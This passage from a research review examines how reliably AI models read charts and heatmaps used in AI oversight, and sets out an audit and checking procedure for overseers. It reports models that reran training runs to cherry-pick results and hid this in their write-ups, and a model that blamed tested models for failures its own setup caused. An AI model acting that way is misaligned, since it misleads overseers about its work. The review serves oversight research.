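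These results provide little evidence about current models. They also don't show whether a model can report a map's actual scores, because the researchers judged the text and not the numbers. A better test would use maps drawn from known scores and require the model to report the peak value, its location and the order of the main regions.

### Does the conclusion follow?

A sharply focused map does not mean that the answer is right, because a model can attend to the right place and still misread it. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models and found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated their attention was and whether they answered correctly. Hiding the top 30% of attended patches did lower accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so those patches mattered.

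A heatmap also shows which area of the image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area did. Red over the heart could mean that the model responded to the heart's size, or to a pacemaker in front of it. To find out, the overseer would have to remove the pacemaker from the image and run the model again.

People can also draw a consistent but wrong lesson from a bad heatmap. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used explanations to predict an AI's decisions in 20 cases. According to the paper, an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. A fluent AI summary of the heatmap could make this misunderstanding harder to notice.

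### Agents that test their own readings

Some AI agents follow up a heatmap with experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, which used GPT-4V to work out what individual neurons in image models respond to. For each image, MAIA received a number for the strength of the neuron's response and a masked copy showing the region that activated it most. The number avoids the scaling problem because it distinguishes weak responses from strong ones. MAIA could then edit the image, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, and measure the response again.

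The researchers tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of comparisons with those of MILAN, an earlier method that did no experiments. They also preferred MAIA's in 53% of comparisons with human experts' descriptions, although the experts described only a quarter of the neurons. These tests evaluated the whole system, so they don't show how well GPT-4V read the masked images.

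MAIA still needed supervision because it drew conclusions from small samples and favoured evidence for its first guess. To limit these errors, it could use a separate instance of GPT-4V, without the record of earlier experiments, to describe the highlighted regions. An overseer can do the same by giving a second model the heatmap but not the diagnosis. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor to MAIA that also has a tool for describing highlighted regions.

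Heatmaps seem to help models with this kind of work. In early results from *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding attention heatmaps to the example images raised the accuracy score of automatic descriptions by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of model matters too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that open models used in MAIA wrote code that didn't run and lost track of the images in long prompts.

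High scores for interpretability agents should be interpreted cautiously. Many evaluations check whether an agent reaches the same conclusion as an earlier human analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that this can hide memorisation, since an agent may have seen the published analysis in training.

### Reporting internal activity in words

A tool can also describe a model's internal activity in text instead of a heatmap. The overseer then doesn't depend on colour scaling or on a model's reading of colours. However, the text still has to reflect what the model did, and it may not name a region of the image that someone could hide to test the description.

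Just putting attribution scores into words doesn't seem to help much. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth found that models' own written reasoning helped much more with such predictions than attribution scores in words. That paper also warns that an AI reader can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the answer itself. A good prediction is then weak evidence that the explanation was accurate.

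Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, reports that these oracles have not clearly improved the work of interpretability agents.

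## How errors reach the overseer and how to catch them

An overseer usually receives a model's reading of a chart as a few sentences of prose. If the prose is wrong or omits something important, it does harm only if the overseer believes it and doesn't catch the error in time. Researchers have rarely traced errors from the model's prose through to the harm for charts used in AI oversight. Most of the evidence comes from people using AI for data analysis, document review or general questions, so it is better for identifying where errors are likely to get through than for estimating how often they do.

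### What the summary leaves out

A model that reads every value correctly still has to decide which ones to report. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings.

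*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. Epoch had meanwhile dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Drawing a chart now seems easier for these models than judging what matters in it.

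Readers often fail to notice omissions in an AI's analysis. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals written accounts of eight AI data analyses. Each account came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. Participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Most didn't notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, although they worked in the field. Every participant missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad decision.

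Setting out the analysis in separate steps helped people notice one omission. The AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the analysis was written in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine did in a second survey that used separate steps. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed.

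An overseer can give the model a fixed list of measures to report every time, including those that haven't changed, so that any omission is easy to see. With such a list, reports on LLMZero's science run would have had a line for entropy even while the validation score was rising.

### How wording affects the reader

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested a situation similar to an overseer reading an attribution heatmap. They showed 128 people saliency maps and other visual explanations of AI decisions in seven scenarios, with and without a text about the image written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the plots by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI by 0.26. The gains were largest for people with the least experience of such plots, who are probably also the least able to spot a mistake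 in the text. People's ratings of their own understanding could rise even if the text was wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* offers a measure of that risk:

false trust = wrong answers that people judged correct / all answers that people judged correct

In that 2026 experiment, people judged more of a model's answers to be correct when they also saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern from earlier research, in which explanations made people follow AI advice more often without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

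Human checking sometimes does little to lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Suppose an overseer accepted chart readings at the same rates and 90% of the readings were right. Out of 1,000 readings, the overseer would accept 693 right ones and 61 wrong ones, so 8.1% of the accepted readings would be wrong, compared with 10% if the overseer accepted everything without checking. Chart readings may be easier to check than those questions, but only if the overseer looks at the chart.

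Statements of confidence can mislead too. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people trusted chatbot answers labeled high-confidence slightly more, and their trust fell most when one of these answers turned out to be wrong. Some took "confidence" to mean the probability of being right, while others thought it meant that sources agreed or that the AI had already verified its answer. A numerical range such as "0.66 to 0.68" avoids this ambiguity, and the overseer can check it against the log.

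Text can also supply causes that a chart doesn't show. *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026) asked people to interpret charts first alone and then with accompanying text. In 31 of 120 responses, people guessed at a cause from the chart but noted that they might be wrong. Reading the text often led people to add causal explanations. This helps when the text is accurate, but models' explanations of charts are often speculative.

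### Whether anyone opens the chart

An overseer who checks a random quarter of summaries against their charts will miss at least three quarters of the errors that only the charts would reveal, however carefully they check.

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to draw and interpret charts. Each person did three tasks with data on films or cars and recorded three to five insights per task. Across the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced 178 charts and misinterpreted 33 of them. Participants did little checking and recorded 11 false insights, roughly 4% to 6% of the total. They rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5.

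In that study, the same AI drew the charts and described them, so a flawed chart could appear to confirm a flawed description. Clutter and repeated colours in the charts also made some of the AI's statements hard to verify. Seven practitioners quoted in *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) also described AI-generated charts as convincing but hard to verify.

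Building checks into software doesn't guarantee that people will want to use them. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI literature-review system with mandatory checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants still rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams. People who saw more errors used it less. An overseer who never opens the charts won't see the errors, and so has no reason to rely on the model less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so overseers may not treat a misread simple chart as a stronger warning than a misread complex one.

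Readers who cannot see an image do not get that feedback. According to *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), earlier research found that when blind and low-vision people believed an image recogniser's output was right, they were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right.

### When faults are rare

Most training runs and dashboard panels are healthy, so even a fairly accurate model can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 run in 50 is faulty, and a model reading the plots catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches 19 of the 20 faults and raises 49 false alarms on the 980 healthy runs. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are real.

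The clean reports look much better, since the model is wrong about only one of the 932 runs it calls healthy. The table compares this model with one that catches 60% of faults and has the same false-alarm rate.

| In 1,000 runs | Catches 95% | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 19 | 12 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 8 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 28% | 20% |
| Clean reports that hide a fault | 1 in 932 | 1 in 117 |

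The weaker model misses eight times as many faults, but an overseer who investigated only the alarms would hardly notice, because the number of alarms falls from 68 to 61 and most are false in both cases.

False alarms can also make the first model perform like the second. If an overseer tired of them and dismissed half of all alarms without looking, the system would catch 9 or 10 of the 20 faults instead of 19. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make about two thirds of the alarms real, and would probably do more to keep the overseer's attention than a small improvement in the catch rate.

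Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that called every run healthy would be right 98% of the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a single pass rate for OpenAI's agents, but an overseer would need separate rates for faults caught and false alarms to do this calculation.

### When a second reader helps

People who rely on image descriptions already ask for second opinions. Blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) cross-checked descriptions with other AI tools, and one asked about colours a couple of times before trusting the answer. How much a second opinion helps depends on why the first description was wrong.

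Suppose two models each catch 95% of faults, have a 5% false alarm rate, and make independent errors. Both miss a given fault 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The overseer can act when either model raises an alarm or only when both do. The table again assumes 1,000 runs with 20 faults.

| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 19 | 49 | 28% |
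| Either model raises an alarm | almost 20 | 96 | 17% |
| Both models raise an alarm | 18 | 2 | 88% |

Requiring both alarms to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about one more fault. A team that needs to catch every fault it can would act on either alarm and investigate about 116 alarms instead of 68.

These gains shrink when the errors have a shared cause. Suppose each model misses 5 faults in 100, and 3 of the 5 are on plots where a pop-up covers the legend. Neither model can read those plots, so slightly more than 3 faults in 100 get past both models, about 12 times as many as if their errors were independent. Adding a third model can't bring this below 3. A leading question that the overseer sends to both models has the same effect, and so does an unreadable label, especially since many models guess without saying so.

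Different models seem to share many chart errors, although no study here measured the overlap directly. Masry and colleagues examined 150 sampled answers from ChartQAPro and found that both open and closed models struggled with crowded charts and with values that had to be read from the height or area of a mark. Shin and colleagues found that noise and covered areas led models to invent values and misread trends more often. In PlotChain, models from three developers all failed every bandpass plot.

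Models may also agree on the same wrong answer. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) tested models on charts with misleading designs. For most models, correct answers and errors caused by the misleading feature together made up more than 75% of answers, and other errors about 20%. Two models that misread an inverted axis would probably both report a rise as a fall, and their agreement would look like confirmation. But similar error rates don't prove that the models failed on the same charts.

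Stanford AIMS Lab has published question-by-question CharXiv results, which could show how often two models get the same questions wrong on that test. If each model gets 17% of questions wrong, both would be wrong on about 3% if their errors were independent, and on 17% if their errors overlapped completely. Anyone choosing a second model could pick the one whose errors overlap least with the first model's, even if it scores slightly lower.

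A person can be a more independent reader, but less so after seeing what the models wrote. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up their own correct answers more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a finding that people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors.

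The overseer should therefore look at the plot and write down a judgment before reading the summary. Research reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that requiring people to decide before they see AI advice can reduce overreliance. Deciding first takes more effort, and people tend to like such systems less.

### How much an audit can show

An overseer can estimate a model's error rate by checking a random sample of its readings against the log. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n readings is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

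(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the overseer checks 60 chart readings and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.9%. With 300 readings and no errors, that limit falls to 1.0%. One error among the 60 raises it to about 7.7%. Finding no errors in ten readings provides little reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

An audit's result applies only to charts like those in its sample. An audit of single-line loss curves provides little evidence about how well a model reads a crowded dashboard, and a new model version or plotting style requires a new audit. If all the readings come from a few plots, the errors may cluster, and the sample then provides less information than its size suggests.

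A random audit also reveals little about rare faults. If 1 run in 50 is faulty, a sample of 60 runs contains 1.2 faulty runs on average and has a 30% chance of containing none. To measure the catch rate, the team needs to plant known faults. It can take the log of a healthy run, insert a spike or a late rise in validation loss, and redraw the plot with the usual code.

Ten planted faults are usually enough to tell a good reader from a bad one. A model that catches 95% of faults will catch at least nine of the ten 91% of the time, while one that catches 60% will do so only 5% of the time. Proving a high catch rate takes many more faults. A model that catches all of 20 planted faults could still have a true catch rate of 86%, and to show that its rate is at least 95%, it would have to catch about 60 without a miss.

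### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a team that uses AI summaries of plots.

1. Draw the plots from the log with the team's own code. Print tick labels on every panel, and keep the legend clear of the data.
2. Ask neutral questions. "Describe each line from step 2,000 to step 10,000" assumes less than "Has the reward recovered since the fix?" Tell the model to list anything it can't read.
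3. Require every value to come with its run, axis, units and step, such as "run B, validation score on the left axis, 0.66 to 0.68 at step 5,000". A swapped legend entry or a wrong axis is then easier to spot. Keep causes in a separate list marked as guesses.
4. Link each value to the query and the rows of the log behind it.
5. Repeat the question in a new conversation for any reading that would change a decision, and give it to a second model with few errors in common with the first. Treat disagreement as a reason to look, and agreement as weaker evidence.
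6. Mix planted faults and healthy charts into the normal work, and record the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.
7. Have a person inspect every alarm, a random sample of clean reports, and every plot on which a missed fault would be costly. For the costly ones, the person should look before reading the summary.

A link to source records helps only if someone can use it. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which describes a system that answers blind readers' questions about scientific documents, notes that such references let people inspect the records but don't establish that an answer is correct. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* describes an earlier study of 22 analysts in which those comfortable with code read the code, while others preferred written explanations or went back to the original data. Showing the query beside the rows it returned would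 suit both groups.

The linked extract shouldn't be too narrow either. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes research in which people who checked AI output against an excerpt were more likely to miss key information. For example, three rows of a log can confirm that the score was 0.67 at step 5,000 without showing that it had been 0.70 earlier.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

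Checking all of a model's output probably takes a lot of time. One analyst in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) tried and found it slow and not always feasible. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes overreliance as often rational, because people skip a check when they expect it to take more effort than it's worth.

The procedure above saves time because the engineer doesn't inspect every plot. Suppose an engineer has 100 runs to review and needs two minutes for each, or 200 minutes in all. With a model that catches 95% of faults, the engineer might spend 10 minutes on the summaries, 14 on about seven alarms and 10 on five randomly chosen clean reports. That takes 34 minutes and saves 166. After 12 batches like this, the engineer has also audited 60 clean reports.

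This model misses 0.1 faults per 100 runs, so the time saved is worthwhile if each missed fault wastes less than about 28 hours of work (166 minutes divided by 0.1). With a model that catches only 60% of faults, the limit is about three and a half hours. These limits assume that an engineer who inspected every plot would miss nothing, and they would be higher if the engineer were tired and missed some faults. When a run takes weeks of computing, even the better model doesn't justify skipping the plots.

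The model can still improve accuracy when a person has to inspect everything anyway. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied legal reviewers who checked cases against a list of requirements. Reviewers with AI help caught most of the AI's mistakes and were generally more accurate than either the AI or unassisted reviewers. They relied on some wrong recommendations but gained more from the right ones. The result may not carry over to charts, and *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that people and AI together often do worse than one of them would alone.

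Teams can also make each check quicker. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), 18 people found an AI's analyses easier to verify when the software divided the work into steps or phases that they could edit. If one click on a chart summary opened the relevant part of the log, a check could take seconds.

### When a model reports on itself

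The errors discussed so far are mistakes in reading or judgment. A model that summarises evidence about its own work may also be biased towards making that work look good, and more accurate chart reading wouldn't remove that bias.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

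Reporting only the best run can raise a score considerably. If a method's score varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will average 1.2 points above the method's true level, and the best of ten will average 1.5 points above it. A chart of the best run and a summary of that chart would both be accurate, so comparing the reported values with that run's log would reveal nothing wrong.

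The overseer needs a log of every run the model started, including abandoned ones, kept by software the model can't edit. A different model or a person should then write the summary, preferably without knowing whose results they are. Asking the original model to review its own work is a weak substitute, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Some planted charts should show the model's own results, because a model could read other systems' charts accurately and still play down faults in its own.
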